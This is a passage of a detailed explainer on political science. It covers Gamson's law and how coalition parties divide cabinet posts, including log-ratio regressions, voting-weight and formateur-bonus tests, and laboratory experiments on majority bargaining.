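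Ordinary regression treats each party as an independent observation, but the parties' shares of a cabinet must add up to 100%. If C has 25% of the posts in a two-party government, A must have 75%. The second figure adds no information, so counting both makes the results look more certain than they are.

Researchers who noticed this usually dropped one party at random from each government. Martin and Vanberg had done so themselves in an earlier study, which left them with 602 of their 910 parties. Dropping a party removes the duplication in two-party governments, but in larger ones the remaining parties still compete for the same posts.

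Dropping a party also doesn't make the predicted shares add up to 100%. Warwick and Druckman's unweighted line predicts 21.3% of the posts for C and 71.8% for A, which leaves 6.9% unassigned. If two parties bring 40% and 60% of the coalition's seats, it predicts 38.6% and 54.5% of the posts. Both predictions are below the parties' seat contributions, which is impossible if the two parties share the whole cabinet.

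This is because a regression line of this kind always passes through the average of the data. The data cover 807 parties in 268 governments, so the average party has about a third of its coalition's seats and posts. The line therefore predicts more than a proportional share of posts for every party with less than a third of the seats, and less than a proportional share for every party with more. The predictions add up to 100% in three-party governments but to about 107% in four-party ones.

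Martin and Vanberg found the same problem with their own fitted line. Its predictions added up to less than 95% of the cabinet in 46% of governments and to more than 105% in another 31%. Rescaling the predictions would make them add up, but the size of the correction would differ between governments, so the adjusted figures would no longer follow from the estimated slope and intercept.

A party's share of posts can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the relationship between seats and posts may also curve near those limits, in which case a straight line would fit poorly there. For example, a party with 3% of the posts could gain 20 percentage points but can't lose more than three.

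Martin and Vanberg tested ordinary regression on simulated three-party governments with a known relationship between seats and posts, equivalent to a slope of about 0.74. The regression slightly underestimated the slope when the parties had similar numbers of posts and overestimated it when one party dominated. In the most lopsided cabinets, where one party had at least 80% of the posts, it gave a slope of about 0.87. The regression's 95% confidence intervals should have contained the true slope 95% of the time, but they almost never did once one party had roughly two thirds of the posts.

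### The log-ratio method

Martin and Vanberg's solution is the *isometric log-ratio* method, which they took from mathematical geology. It replaces shares with ratios between parties and then takes the natural logarithm, written ln. If C has three posts and A has nine, the ratio is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.10. Equal numbers of posts give 0. The result can be any positive or negative number, so it isn't limited to a fixed range as shares are to 0–100%. A two-party government also gives one number instead of two.

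With more parties, the method compares the smallest with all its larger partners combined, then the next smallest with those larger than itself, and so on until two parties are left. Each comparison is called a *balance*:

balance = ln(party's share ÷ geometric mean of its larger partners' shares)

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. In a government where A and B have 45 seats each and C has 10, the first seat balance compares C's seats with the geometric mean of A's and B's, which gives ln(10/45), or −1.50. The second compares A's seats with B's and is 0. A government has one fewer balance than it has parties, so the 910 parties in Martin and Vanberg's data produced 602 balances.

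Political scientists had already used a simpler log-ratio method to study elections. It compares every party with one fixed reference party, such as the British Conservatives, who stand in almost every constituency. Governments in different countries have no common party to use as the reference, but the isometric method needs only the parties in each government.

Martin and Vanberg calculated the balances for both seats and posts and fitted a line to them. Under strict proportionality, the line would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept was very close to 0, so parties of equal size tend to get equal numbers of posts, but the slope was only 0.71.

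With this slope, if a party's seats rise by 4% relative to its partners' seats, its posts rise by about 3% relative to theirs. To compare the slope with earlier ones, Martin and Vanberg converted it to the ordinary scale by dividing *e* to the power 0.71 by *e*, which gives about 0.75. They describe the conversion as approximate. The usual regression gives 0.80, so posts follow seats less closely than researchers had thought.

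For C in a government with A, the calculation has three steps:

seat balance = ln(10/45) = −1.504

post balance = 0.71 × −1.504 = −1.068

C's posts ÷ A's posts = *e* to the power −1.068 = 0.344

C therefore gets 0.344 posts for every post A gets, so its share of the cabinet is 0.344 ÷ 1.344, or 25.6%. A gets the remaining 74.4%. Raising each party's seats to the power 0.71 and dividing by the sum of the results gives the same shares.

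| Estimate for C with 10 of 55 seats | Share of the cabinet | Out of 12 | Compared with its seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proportionality | 18.2% | 2.2 | equal |
| Warwick and Druckman, simple count | 21.3% | 2.6 | 17% more |
| Warwick and Druckman, weighted by importance | 20.5% | 2.5 | 13% more |
| Martin and Vanberg, log-ratio | 25.6% | 3.1 | 41% more |

The log-ratio estimate is about halfway between C's seat contribution and one third, the share C would get as a partner in the basic Baron-Ferejohn model. It counts all posts equally, so it is comparable with the 21.3% figure rather than the 20.5% one. If small parties' posts are less important than average, C's share of the cabinet's value would be somewhat below 25.6%.

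The gap between the two unweighted estimates depends on the number of parties in the government. If A, B and C governed together, C would hold 10% of the coalition's seats. Its estimated share of the posts would be 14.8% with the straight line and 14.7% with the log-ratio method. The estimates for C differ in a two-party government mainly because the straight line is based on an average of three parties.

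The log-ratio method doesn't favour every small party, either. In a two-party coalition, it gives a party with less than about 5% of the coalition's seats a smaller share of the cabinet than the straight line does. The straight line gives almost 7% of the cabinet even to a party with hardly any seats.

### How far to trust the lower slope

In the simulations, the log-ratio method recovered the true slope almost exactly, but Martin and Vanberg had generated the artificial cabinets with a log-ratio equation. The simulations therefore show how badly ordinary regression would do if real cabinets followed such an equation, but they don't show that real cabinets do.

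The real cabinets provide better evidence. When Martin and Vanberg compared predicted with actual portfolio shares, the total squared error of the ordinary regression was 56% higher than that of the log-ratio model. The ordinary regression predicted too many posts for parties with the smallest shares and too few for those with the largest. Some of the improvement may arise because the log-ratio model also lets the slope differ between governments.

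Indivisible posts could also lower the log-ratio slope. If a party with 2% of a coalition's seats gets one post out of fifteen, its seat balance is ln(2/98), or −3.89, and its post balance is ln(1/14), or −2.64. The second figure is 0.68 times the first, which corresponds to a slope slightly below Martin and Vanberg's average, even though the party has the fewest posts a governing party can have. The effect on the average depends on how many very small parties are in the data.

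A single cabinet can rarely show which estimate is better. In a government with A, the straight line gives C 2.6 of the twelve posts, and the log-ratio method gives it 3.1. The log-ratio estimate would be closer if C got three posts, but the straight-line estimate would be closer if it got two.

### Differences between governments

Using log-ratios, Martin and Vanberg found that how closely posts followed seats varied significantly between governments. In 148 of the 308 governments, posts followed seats significantly less closely than the ordinary regression implied, and in 17 they followed more closely. The older regressions had suggested that posts followed seats in much the same way everywhere, and Martin and Vanberg found no significant variation when they let the slope of the ordinary regression vary between governments.

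The imbalance between 148 and 17 partly reflects the lower average slope, since Martin and Vanberg compared each government with the older, higher estimate. The slopes of individual governments are also uncertain. A two-party government provides only one split of posts, so its estimated slope depends heavily on the pattern in all the other governments. An unusual split could reflect a weaker link between seats and posts in that government, or just one extra ministry.

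Differences between countries explain only some of the variation. Martin and Vanberg also found significant differences between governments in the same country, and concluded that the circumstances of each negotiation matter more than a country's stable institutions. Martin says in Bocconi University's *A Bocconi study challenges the “law” governing the distribution of power* that Gamson "wasn't wrong" but that his law is really a tendency.

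In the running example, the differences could amount to about one post. In their simulations, Martin and Vanberg gave the slopes a standard deviation of 0.13, which means that about two thirds of them lay within 0.13 of the average. If real slopes vary as much around 0.71, most lie between 0.58 and 0.84. Of the twelve posts, C would get 29% (3.5 posts) at the lower end and 22% (2.6 posts) at the upper end. C would get a third of the cabinet if the slope fell to 0.46, and half only if it were zero, meaning that seats made no difference to how the governing parties divided the posts.

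## Seats or bargaining power: the tests on real governments

Seats predict the division of cabinet posts among governing parties much better than voting weights do. Voting weight matters more for getting into government. In the running example, the best available estimates put C in government almost as often as A or B, but give it only about a quarter of the posts when it is there. Researchers took more than a decade to separate these two effects, partly because they were testing different versions of Gamson's law.

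### Replacing seats with voting weights

Bargaining models make predictions about voting weights, but until the early 2000s researchers tested them with seats. Ansolabehere and colleagues argued that seats are a poor substitute, since a party with 10 seats out of 100 can be pivotal or never needed for a majority. They suspected that using seats had hidden an advantage for formateurs, because regression tends to underestimate the effect of a variable measured with error and can also get the effects of other variables wrong.

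They fitted an equation to 682 governing parties in fourteen countries:

portfolio share = 0.07 + 1.12 × share of the legislature's voting weight + 0.15 if the party is the formateur

The last term is the formateur's bonus of 15 percentage points, or about two posts in the average government, which had fifteen. The bonus rose to 25 points when Ansolabehere and colleagues counted the prime minister's post as three ordinary ones.

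The coefficient on voting weight estimates how much a partner's share of posts rises with its share of voting weight. At 1.12, it is close to the 1 that the basic Baron-Ferejohn model predicts and far from the almost 2 that demand bargaining predicts in most legislatures. But the Baron-Ferejohn model also predicts an average bonus of about 45 points, three times the estimate. A bonus of 15 points would fit a coefficient of about 1.55 rather than 1.12. Neither theory explains the constant of 0.07, which amounts to about one post for every governing party regardless of its weight. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggested that posts may be too indivisible for exact bargaining, or that parties may follow a norm of giving each partner at least one.

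For C as a partner, the equation gives

0.07 + 1.12 × 1/3 = 0.443

or 44% of the posts. Ansolabehere and colleagues also fitted equations with seats in place of weights, which give very different results.

| Measure of a party's strength | Formateur's bonus | C's share as A's partner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the legislature's voting weight | 15 points | 44% |
| Share of the legislature's seats | 7 points | 22% |
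| Share of the coalition's seats | 1 point | 22% |

The choice of measure doubles C's predicted share and determines whether leading a government seems to bring a party extra posts. One reason is that formateurs, the parties that lead the coalition talks, are usually large. Suppose every cabinet followed seats exactly, so that A led the talks and got 82% of the posts in a government with C. A and C have the same voting weight, so an equation without seats can't attribute the 64-point gap between them to A's size, and attributes it to A's role as formateur instead.

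Ansolabehere and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping every coalition led by the largest party, and the bonus was still 14 points. So the result doesn't depend on the very largest parties, but a formateur can be much bigger than its partners without being the largest party in parliament. If B led a government with C, B would still have 45 seats to C's 10.

Ansolabehere and colleagues accepted that size helps parties, but thought it did so by making them more likely to lead. Even after allowing for seats and voting weight, they estimated that the largest party was about twice as likely as the second largest to form the government. If C led a government, their equation would give it 59% of the posts, compared with 23% from the equation with the coalition's seats. Governments led by small parties would therefore be the best test, but they found only one in legislatures with three equal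 weights.

### The 63% average

Those legislatures, which have the same voting weights as the running example, seem to provide the clearest evidence for bargaining theory. In 36 governments, the formateur received 63% of the posts on average. The basic Baron-Ferejohn model predicts 67%, while Ansolabehere and colleagues, who state Gamson's law in voting weights, took the law to predict 50%. The average was about seven standard errors above 50%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

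But this result rejects only the version stated in voting weights. The version stated in seats makes no single prediction for these governments. The three parties had 44%, 39% and 12% of the seats on average. The largest party would therefore get

44 ÷ (44 + 39) = 53%

with the second largest, or

44 ÷ (44 + 12) = 79%

with the smallest. The average of 63% lies between the two. Given how often each party led, seats alone would produce that average if the two larger parties chose the smallest as their partner slightly less than half the time. The average therefore can't show whether formateurs got more because they led or because they were large.

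The variation around the average is more informative. In the basic Baron-Ferejohn model, the formateur gets two thirds of the posts in every such government, though rounding to the nearest whole post could change its share by about three points in a cabinet of fifteen. The actual shares had a standard deviation of 11 points. The seat version comes closer to this, since an even mixture of 53% and 79% would have a standard deviation of 13 points.

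Individual governments show the same pattern. In *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu used the same data as Ansolabehere and colleagues to plot each governing party's share of ministries against its share of the coalition's seats. If the Baron-Ferejohn model were right, formateurs would lie along a horizontal line at two thirds and their partners along another at one third. Instead, the parties lay close to the diagonal on which the two shares are equal. Formateurs received about the same share of ministries as partners of the same size.

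### Testing seats and weights together

Warwick and Druckman, whose regressions on seats gave C 20.5% or 21.3% of the cabinet, replied in 2006 with a regression that included both seats and voting weights. Adding voting weights reduced the average error only from 5.54 percentage points to 5.39, a difference of about a fiftieth of a post in a cabinet of twelve. The improvement should have been considerably larger if posts followed bargaining power and seats mattered only as a rough measure of it.

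Laver and colleagues found much the same with the data from the original study. They estimated that an extra percentage point of the legislature's seats brought a governing party 0.94 points of the posts, while an extra point of voting weight brought 0.26. For C as a partner, their equation gives

0.08 + 0.94 × 0.10 + 0.26 × 1/3 = 0.261

or 26% of the posts. C's pivotal position accounts for almost nine of these 26 points. That part of the estimate is uncertain, however. Laver and colleagues allowed for the possibility that governments in the same country resemble one another, and could then no longer distinguish the effect of voting weight from zero. Warwick and Druckman, who allowed only for links between parties in the same government, did find an effect.

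The two measures are hard to separate because parties with many seats usually have a large voting weight too. Warwick and Druckman therefore looked only at governments whose members all had the same voting weight, which left 127 observations. If posts followed voting weight, these partners would get equal shares whatever their seats, and the slope of posts on seats would be zero, whereas strict proportionality to seats would give a slope of 1.

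The slope was 0.652, and the formateur's bonus was not statistically significant. Both predictions therefore failed, but the slope was closer to 1 than to zero. Their equation gives C about 28% of the cabinet in a government with A, or 3.4 of twelve posts. The slope alone gives nearly the same figure. A has 64 percentage points more of the coalition's seats than C, so it should get

0.652 × 64 ≈ 42

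points more of the posts. If the two parties share the whole cabinet, A gets about 71% and C about 29%.

This is the closest existing test to the running example, because A and C have equal voting weights and very unequal seats. C gets more than its seat contribution of 18%, but less than the third that the basic Baron-Ferejohn model gives a partner, and much less than the half it would get under demand bargaining.

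C also does slightly better than seats alone would predict. In the same calculation, Warwick and Druckman's slopes for all governments give C about 25% with a simple count of posts and 23% with posts weighted by importance. Having the same voting weight as A is therefore worth roughly half a post to C. Warwick and Druckman also found that parties whose bargaining power exceeded their size were more likely than others to get more than a proportional share. Bargaining power seems to affect how parties divide posts, but far less than the models predict.

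With only 127 observations, the difference between the slopes could be partly due to chance. Parties with equal voting weights are also more common in legislatures with few parties, where other things may affect the bargaining.

### Who counts as the formateur

A formateur's bonus is meaningful only if researchers can tell who the formateur was before they know how the talks ended. Laver and colleagues showed that researchers could not. Ansolabehere and colleagues had relied largely on data from Warwick, who told Laver and colleagues that his default rule was to code the party that got the prime minister's post as the formateur. In the 250 governments they examined, every formateur but one was the party that got the post. The exception was Italy's 1993 government under Carlo Ciampi, who had no party.

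The rule for identifying formateurs ignores failed attempts to form a government. In *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues cite the Belgian talks after the 1979 election, which went through seven proposed coalitions and lasted more than 106 days. A party that led one of the failed attempts doesn't count as a formateur in the data, although it had the chance to make an offer. In the basic Baron-Ferejohn model, the first offer always succeeds, so no party leads a failed attempt.

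Sometimes nobody agrees on who is leading the coalition talks. After Germany's election in 2005, the Social Democratic chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, claimed victory because his was the largest single party. Angela Merkel claimed the right to govern because her Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party formed the largest group in parliament. Merkel's talks with the Greens failed, and the liberal Free Democrats refused to join Schröder. By the end of September, the only realistic majority was a coalition of the two rivals, and both still insisted on being chancellor. A researcher who knows that Merkel won can easily call her party the formateur, but could not have done so from the news in September.

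Laver and colleagues tried to identify formateurs from news reports written before each government formed, and concluded that it was impossible. Nobody can therefore use this kind of historical record to test whether leading the talks brings an advantage.

Identifying the formateur as the party that holds the prime minister's post also creates a bonus by itself. That post is one of those the parties divide, so the formateur always has at least one. Counting it three times, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did in some tests, makes the problem worse. Laver and colleagues therefore left the post out of the parties' shares and reran the regressions.

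| Also in the equation | Formateur's bonus, all posts | Formateur's bonus without the prime minister's post |
|---|---|---|
| Voting weight | 15 points | 8 points |
| Voting weight and seats | 7 points | 0 points |
| Voting weight and seats, legislatures with up to five parties | 9 points | 0 points |

They concluded that the bonus had disappeared in all three cases. That is clearly true once the equation includes seats. With voting weight alone, the estimated bonus is still 8 points, but the standard error is 5 points, so the true bonus could easily be zero. As before, the estimate may reflect the greater size of parties that lead governments.

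Leaving out the prime minister's post is also a severe test, because that post may be the main reward for leading. In an average cabinet of fifteen, one post is 6.7%, almost exactly the bonus of 7 points in the equation with both measures. The leading party therefore gets the prime minister's post plus the share that any party with the same seats and voting weight would get. We can't tell from the data whether the party got that post because it led the talks, or whether researchers count it as the leader because it got the post. Either way, one post is far less than the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts for a formateur.

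In *Negotiation in legislatures over government formation* (2011), a later version of their critique, Laver and colleagues also questioned the claim that bargaining would make payoffs proportional to voting weights in larger legislatures. Snyder and colleagues had proved this claim by studying games with many copies of each party. Laver and colleagues objected that copying the parties changes which coalitions can win, so results for the larger game need not hold for the original one.

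One of their counterexamples has voting weights of (4,3,3,2,2), which would fit a legislature with 28, 22, 22, 14 and 14 seats. If all five parties are equally likely to propose, each can expect one fifth of the posts, even though the largest has twice the weight of the smallest. The largest party needs two partners and can use any two of the others, so it gains nothing from choosing a partner with more weight. In legislatures like this, a test based on voting weights may not test what bargaining theory predicts. The objection doesn't affect the running example, where equal weights imply equal expected shares.

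### Getting into government and dividing the posts

All these tests look only at parties that joined a government, so they can't show whether bargaining power helps a party get into government. Cutler and colleagues' 2016 study also includes the parties left in opposition. It covers sixteen parliamentary democracies from 1945 onwards and excludes legislatures in which one party had a majority. For each party, they estimated the probability that it would get no posts and the share it would get if it joined the government. Seats and voting weights could affect the two outcomes differently.

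They fitted the model to 1,000 random subsamples of the data and checked its predictions against parties they had held back. Because Italy alone supplied 22% of the observations, they also gave parties in parliaments with many parties a lower chance of selection. The main model excluded single-party governments but included minority coalitions.

In legislatures with fewer than eight pivotal parties, which are typical of post-war Western Europe, their estimates for staying out of government are

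log-odds of exclusion = 2.31 − 8.14 × share of voting weight − 1.42 × share of seats

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that a party is excluded divided by the probability that it isn't. A value of zero means an even chance, and negative values mean that the party is more likely to get in. For C,

2.31 − 8.14 × 1/3 − 1.42 × 0.10 = −0.55

which corresponds to a 37% chance of exclusion and a 63% chance of being in government. A dummy party with the same 10 seats has no voting weight, so its log-odds are 2.31 − 0.14 = 2.17. It has a 90% chance of exclusion.

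The estimates for posts have a similar form, but there the effect of seats is much larger than that of voting weight:

log-odds of a post = −1.83 + 0.73 × share of voting weight + 4.91 × share of seats

Here a governing party's odds are its share of the posts divided by its partners' combined share. The table applies both equations to the running example and to the legislature with 30, 30, 30 and 10 seats, where the smallest party is a dummy.

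| Party | Share of seats | Share of voting weight | Chance of being in government | Share of posts if in government | Average share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 45% | 33% | 74% | 65% | 48% |
| C | 10% | 33% | 63% | 25% | 16% |
| Dummy party | 10% | 0% | 10% | 21% | 2% |

The last column multiplies each party's chance of being in government by the share of posts it gets when it is. These figures are approximate because the model treats each party separately. The averages for A, B and C add up to 112% instead of 100%.

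C and the dummy party have the same number of seats, so the difference between them is entirely due to voting weight. Almost all of the benefit of being pivotal comes from getting into government, which C is six times as likely to do. Once there, C's share of the posts is only four percentage points higher, or half a post out of twelve.

This also tests what bargaining theory predicts before anyone knows who will govern. Power indices and the basic bargaining models all give C an average of one third of the posts, counting its time in opposition. The estimates of Cutler and colleagues imply about half that. C's voting weight gets it into government nearly as often as the theories predict, but once there it gets a much smaller share of the posts than they predict.

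Voting weight had less influence on entry into government in legislatures with eight or more pivotal parties. Cutler and colleagues chose this threshold because the computing time needed to calculate the weights rose sharply there. Three parties can form seven groups, counting single parties, but eight can form 255 and ten can form 1,023. If politicians can't work out which of these groups would win, they may judge potential partners by their seats instead. Thresholds of seven and nine gave similar results.

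Cutler and colleagues conclude that voting weights no longer predict entry into government in these more complex legislatures, but their estimates suggest a weaker effect rather than none. When there are few pivotal parties, a party with 10% of both the seats and the voting weight has a 21% chance of being in government. That chance rises to 37% if its share of the voting weight doubles, but only to 23% if its share of the seats doubles. When there are many pivotal parties, its chance starts at 28% and rises to 37% with twice the weight or 39% with twice the seats. Voting weight thus loses its advantage over seats as a predictor of entry, while its effect on the division of posts falls to zero.

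The method counts a party as excluded if it holds no posts. A small party that keeps a minority government in office in exchange for laws or spending is therefore treated the same as one that nobody wanted as a partner. If such deals are common, the estimates understate how often a pivotal party gets something for its votes.

### Later tests

More recent work has tried to explain the same pattern. Cox's *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (2021) models talks in which no party has an advantage and everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority takes part, including groups within parties. The model predicts that posts will mostly follow seats, with small parties getting more than their share, and Cox found that it fitted the data better than Browne and Franklin's equation.

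How to define a party's contribution to a coalition remains an open question. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025) note that a party's resources can mean either its seats or its "pivotality".

The lower slope that Martin and Vanberg found with log-ratios leaves more room for bargaining power than the older regressions did. Bocconi University's *The Myth of Perfect Proportionality* describes the result as evidence that small parties often gain a stronger bargaining advantage. That may be right, but the slope compares posts only with seats, so it can't show whether the extra posts go to small parties in general or to those their partners need.

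## Laboratory experiments on dividing a prize by majority vote

In laboratory experiments where any two of three players can form a majority, a player with few votes usually gets almost as much as a partner with many. In the experiment closest to the running example, players with 45, 45 and 9 votes divided $30. When experienced 45-vote players shared the money with only the 9-vote player, they gave that player 42% on average. That share would be five of twelve cabinet posts, while a party like C gets about three in real cabinets.

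Researchers in the laboratory can change a player's votes without changing its power, which is rarely possible with data from real parliaments.

### Early games with three players

In a 1957 study by the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff, groups of three played a modified version of pachisi, a board game in which players race around a track. The three players had weights such as 3, 2 and 2, and players with higher weights moved faster. The strongest player would win if everyone played alone, but any two players could pool their weights, beat the third and divide the prize. The two weaker players tended to unite, which often left the strongest with nothing.

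This fits Gamson's idea that people prefer the partner with the fewest resources. But the strongest player had no good reason to ask for more, because any two players could form a majority. Harold Kelley and John Arrowood suggested in 1960 that players had misunderstood the game. If so, they should have treated one another more equally as they learned the game.

In some experiments, according to De Young's *Effect of Knowledge of Reward and Imposed Divisibility of Reward* (1971), players at first mostly approached the weaker of their two possible partners but later approached both more equally. To test whether experience caused this change, De Young had people play ten games without letting their winnings build up. They became no more likely to treat the two partners equally or to split the reward evenly. The weaker partner's share of the reward was consistently less than half but greater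 than its share of the coalition's resources.

Kline found that some other early studies reported players dividing the prize in proportion to their resources, while others reported equal splits, and thought that flaws in the games could explain both results. The strongest player won if nobody formed a coalition, which gave that player a higher status. The first two players to agree won, so they had a reason to accept almost any terms quickly. The prizes were also worth little, so players may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted.

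### More votes but no more power

Frechette and colleagues avoided most of these problems in an experiment that followed the rules of the Baron-Ferejohn model. Students at Ohio State University divided $30 in groups of three, and the prize stayed the same size if a proposal failed. They played ten games, changing groups after each, and received $8 for taking part plus their winnings from one randomly chosen game. The experienced players are those who returned for a second session.

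In one version, each student had 33 votes. In another, two students had 45 votes each and the third had 9, and a player's chance of proposing was proportional to their votes. If coalition partners divided the money in proportion to their votes, a 9-vote player would get 17% in a coalition with a 45-vote player. The Baron-Ferejohn model predicts that any partner gets 33%, however many votes they have.

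In their first session, 45-vote proposers who formed a two-player coalition gave 39% of the prize to a 9-vote partner and 48% to another 45-vote player. Novices may have thought that players with more votes deserved a larger share. Among experienced players, the figures were 42% and 43%, a difference of about 30 cents for 36 extra votes.

Experienced 9-vote players kept only 46% when they proposed a two-player coalition. This average is based on few cases because they rarely got to propose, so it may not mean that they were in a weaker position. In another version with the same votes, where all three players had an equal chance of proposing, 9-vote proposers kept 52%.

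Votes also influenced the choice of partner less than Gamson's theory implies, since 45-vote players did not always choose the smallest player. When chances of proposing were proportional to votes, experienced 45-vote players offered money to the 9-vote player in 77% of their proposals and to the other 45-vote player in 47%. Some proposals offered money to both. When all players were equally likely to propose, the figures were 61% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Baron-Ferejohn model also predicts a preference for the small player only when chances of proposing are proportional to votes.

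Votes had a larger role in an earlier experiment by Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton. They also varied votes and chances of proposing, but players got nothing if they had not agreed after five rounds. Frechette and colleagues report that coalition members' shares were either proportional to their votes or more equal than that. The deadline makes the effect of votes harder to isolate, because players' prospects change from round to round.

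### Competing demands and payment per vote

Fréchette and colleagues then tested whether votes matter more when players state competing demands, as in Morelli's model. Three students divided $50. In the unequal version, two students had two votes each and the third had one.

Each student represented a block of votes but at first kept all the money that the block won, whereas a party has to share its ministries among its members. Giving $25 each to a student with two votes and a student with one vote seems fair, but less so if the first student represents two people who must share the money.

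The researchers therefore added a version in which each student took home their block's winnings divided by its number of votes. For a two-vote player and a one-vote player to take home the same amount, the two-vote player's block had to win twice as much, which is also what Gamson's law predicts.

| Experiment with experienced players | Smallest player's share if proportional to votes | Share predicted by the bargaining model | Actual share |
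|---|---|---|---|
| One offer at a time, 45–45–9, smallest player as partner | 17% | 33% | 42% |
| Competing demands, 2–2–1, each player keeps everything | 33% | 50% | 49% |
| Competing demands, 2–2–1, payment divided by votes | 33% | 50% | 46% |

Payment per vote helped the larger blocks at first. In the first session, one-vote players got 42% of the prize on average, and 55% of them received a share closer to one third than to one half. In the second session, that proportion fell to 27%, and in the last five games it was zero. One-vote players learned that they could ask for nearly half even when their partners would take home much less. With 46% of the prize, a one-vote player took home $23, while the partner won $27 for the larger block but kept only $13.50.

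The desire for equal pay per person therefore seems too weak to produce Gamson's law by itself, at least among students who don't know one another. But it did move the division slightly towards the larger block, even after players had gained experience.

### Why proposers settled for less

Proposers also got less than the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts. With three equal players, experienced proposers who formed two-player coalitions kept 55% of the prize, compared with the predicted 67%. Their advantage over an even two-way split was less than a third of the predicted advantage.

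The main reason was that other players voted against low offers. In the experiments of Frechette and colleagues without a cost of delay, players rejected at least 97% of offers below a third. They accepted offers of exactly a third only about half the time, although the model implies that they should always accept. Suppose a proposer offers $10 of the $30. Half the time the offer passes and the proposer keeps $20. The other half, the talks start again, and the proposer can expect $10 on average:

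0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15

That is no better than an even split that is sure to pass. Frechette and colleagues calculated that proposers would earn the most by offering between 45% and 50%, and the proposers' actual offers were close to this.

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, found the same problem with five players and a prize of $60. When all players had one vote, a proposer needed two partners, and the model predicts that each would accept $12. In the first session, the lowest offer a player would accept averaged $13.39, but it varied between players, so an offer of that amount had only an even chance of being accepted by each partner. The most profitable offer was $17.57 to each partner, and proposers offered $17.75 on average. Experienced proposers in three-player coalitions kept 40% of the prize, compared with a prediction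 of 60% and an equal share of 33%.

Players seemed to reject low offers because of what they themselves would get. Their votes depended mainly on their own share, and they showed almost no concern for players who got nothing.

Shrinking the prize after each failed vote made partners accept less, but the drop was much smaller than the model predicts. In one version of the three-player game, each failed vote halved the prize, so under the model proposers should have kept 83% and offered 17%. Experienced players asked for 61% in their last three games, compared with 55% when the prize did not shrink, and their partners still resisted offers below a third.

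No version of this experiment tested the prediction that C could get as little as 13% of the posts if it rarely leads the talks and delay makes a deal worth less. When the prize shrank with delay, all players were equally likely to propose. But people who turn down offers of much less than a third would probably also turn down 13%, even if refusing meant a worse deal later.

### When extra votes bring extra power

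The five-player experiments also included a game in which one player had three votes and the others had one each, so the three-vote player needed only one partner. In this game the extra votes did give that player more power, as well as more money.

Experienced three-vote players kept 67% of the prize when they proposed a two-player coalition under the Baron-Ferejohn rules, and 81% when they made the first demand under the demand rules. Their one-vote partners got the rest. By comparison, a one-vote player who proposed to equals kept 40%. So the players recognised and used an advantage in bargaining power, though they gave little weight to extra votes that didn't bring one.

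With payment per vote, three-vote players could take home only a third of their winnings, so they insisted on a larger share of the prize. Under the Baron-Ferejohn rules without payment per vote, one-vote players who proposed a coalition with an experienced three-vote player gave that player 48% of the prize. With payment per vote, they gave 73%, close to the 75% of the coalition's votes that the three-vote player supplied. The Baron-Ferejohn model predicts 43% in both cases. Having to share the winnings can therefore push a division close to proportionality, but in this game the larger block also had more power to insist on a proportional share.

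### Field regressions on laboratory data

In the laboratory, researchers know which bargaining rules the players followed, so they can check whether regressions like those run on real cabinets identify the rules correctly. Fréchette and colleagues applied the equation used by Ansolabehere and colleagues to their own five-player data and to data from simulated players who followed each model exactly.

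| Data | Constant | Coefficient on voting weight | Proposer's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cabinets | 0.07 | 1.12 | 15 points |
| One offer at a time, first session | 0.07 | 0.99 | 14 points |
| One offer at a time, second session | 0.13 | 0.75 | 16 points |
| Competing demands, first session | 0.09 | 1.01 | 8 points |
| Competing demands, second session | −0.07 | 1.80 | 9 points |
| Simulated Baron-Ferejohn players | 0.00 | 1.02 | 41 points |
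| Simulated demand bargainers | −0.02 | 1.78 | 0 points |

The regression clearly distinguishes between the two sets of rules for simulated players, but not for students in their first session. A coefficient near 1 with a modest bonus could come from either set. Fréchette and colleagues concluded that the same is probably true of real cabinets, so such regressions can't show how politicians bargain.

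The second session weakens this conclusion somewhat, because the coefficient for competing demands rose to 1.80, almost exactly as the theory predicts. If politicians resemble experienced players, the regression may be more informative than the first session suggests. But it cannot show whether seats or voting weights matter more, because each player's number of votes equaled their voting weight in these five-player games.

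The three-player games do separate the two, and they show how a regression can find proportionality where votes have no effect. Frechette and colleagues simulated players who followed the Baron-Ferejohn model and ignored votes when dividing the prize. The regression gave

share of prize = 0.30 + 0.40 × share of the coalition's votes

The slope arose because players with more votes proposed more often, and proposers kept two thirds of the prize. Large parties also lead most governments in real parliaments, but this can explain only part of the pattern in cabinets, where the slope is about twice as steep. This explanation also requires a large advantage for proposers, but parties that lead governments get little more than partners of the same size.

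Coalition size can have a similar effect. Suppose three players have one vote each. If two of them split the prize equally, each supplies half of the coalition's votes and gets half of the prize. If all three split it equally, each supplies and gets a third. A regression that pools the two coalitions shows a perfect relationship between a player's share of the coalition's votes and share of the prize, although every player has the same number of votes.

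In the three-player demand games, a regression that leaves out the proposer gave a slope of 0.58, partly for this reason. Fréchette and colleagues pooled the equal-vote games with those that paid per vote. When they then counted a partner's votes only if Gamson's theory predicted that the partner would be in the coalition, the slope fell to 0.16. This test is severe because it combines Gamson's rule for dividing the prize with his much less successful prediction about who joins.

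Martin and Vanberg credit Fréchette and colleagues with being the first to drop one party from each coalition in such a regression. Martin and Vanberg's own log-ratio method compares partners within each coalition, which also removes the effect of coalition size. In the games with payment per vote, an experienced one-vote player got 46% and its two-vote partner got about 54%. The slope is the logarithm of the payment ratio divided by the logarithm of the vote ratio, or ln(46/54)/ln(1/2) = 0.23. When players kept everything their block won, the slope was about 0.06. The slope in real cabinets is 0.71, so votes influenced the division far less in the laboratory than seats do in government.

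### Bargaining without fixed turns

Two older experiments came closer to real talks between party leaders than designs in which players take turns at random or submit sealed proposals. Both used the five-player game in which one player has more power. Reinhard Selten and Klaus Schuster let players negotiate face to face in 1968. Abraham Horowitz and Amnon Rapoport limited players to prepared messages in 1974 and prevented them from seeing or hearing each other.

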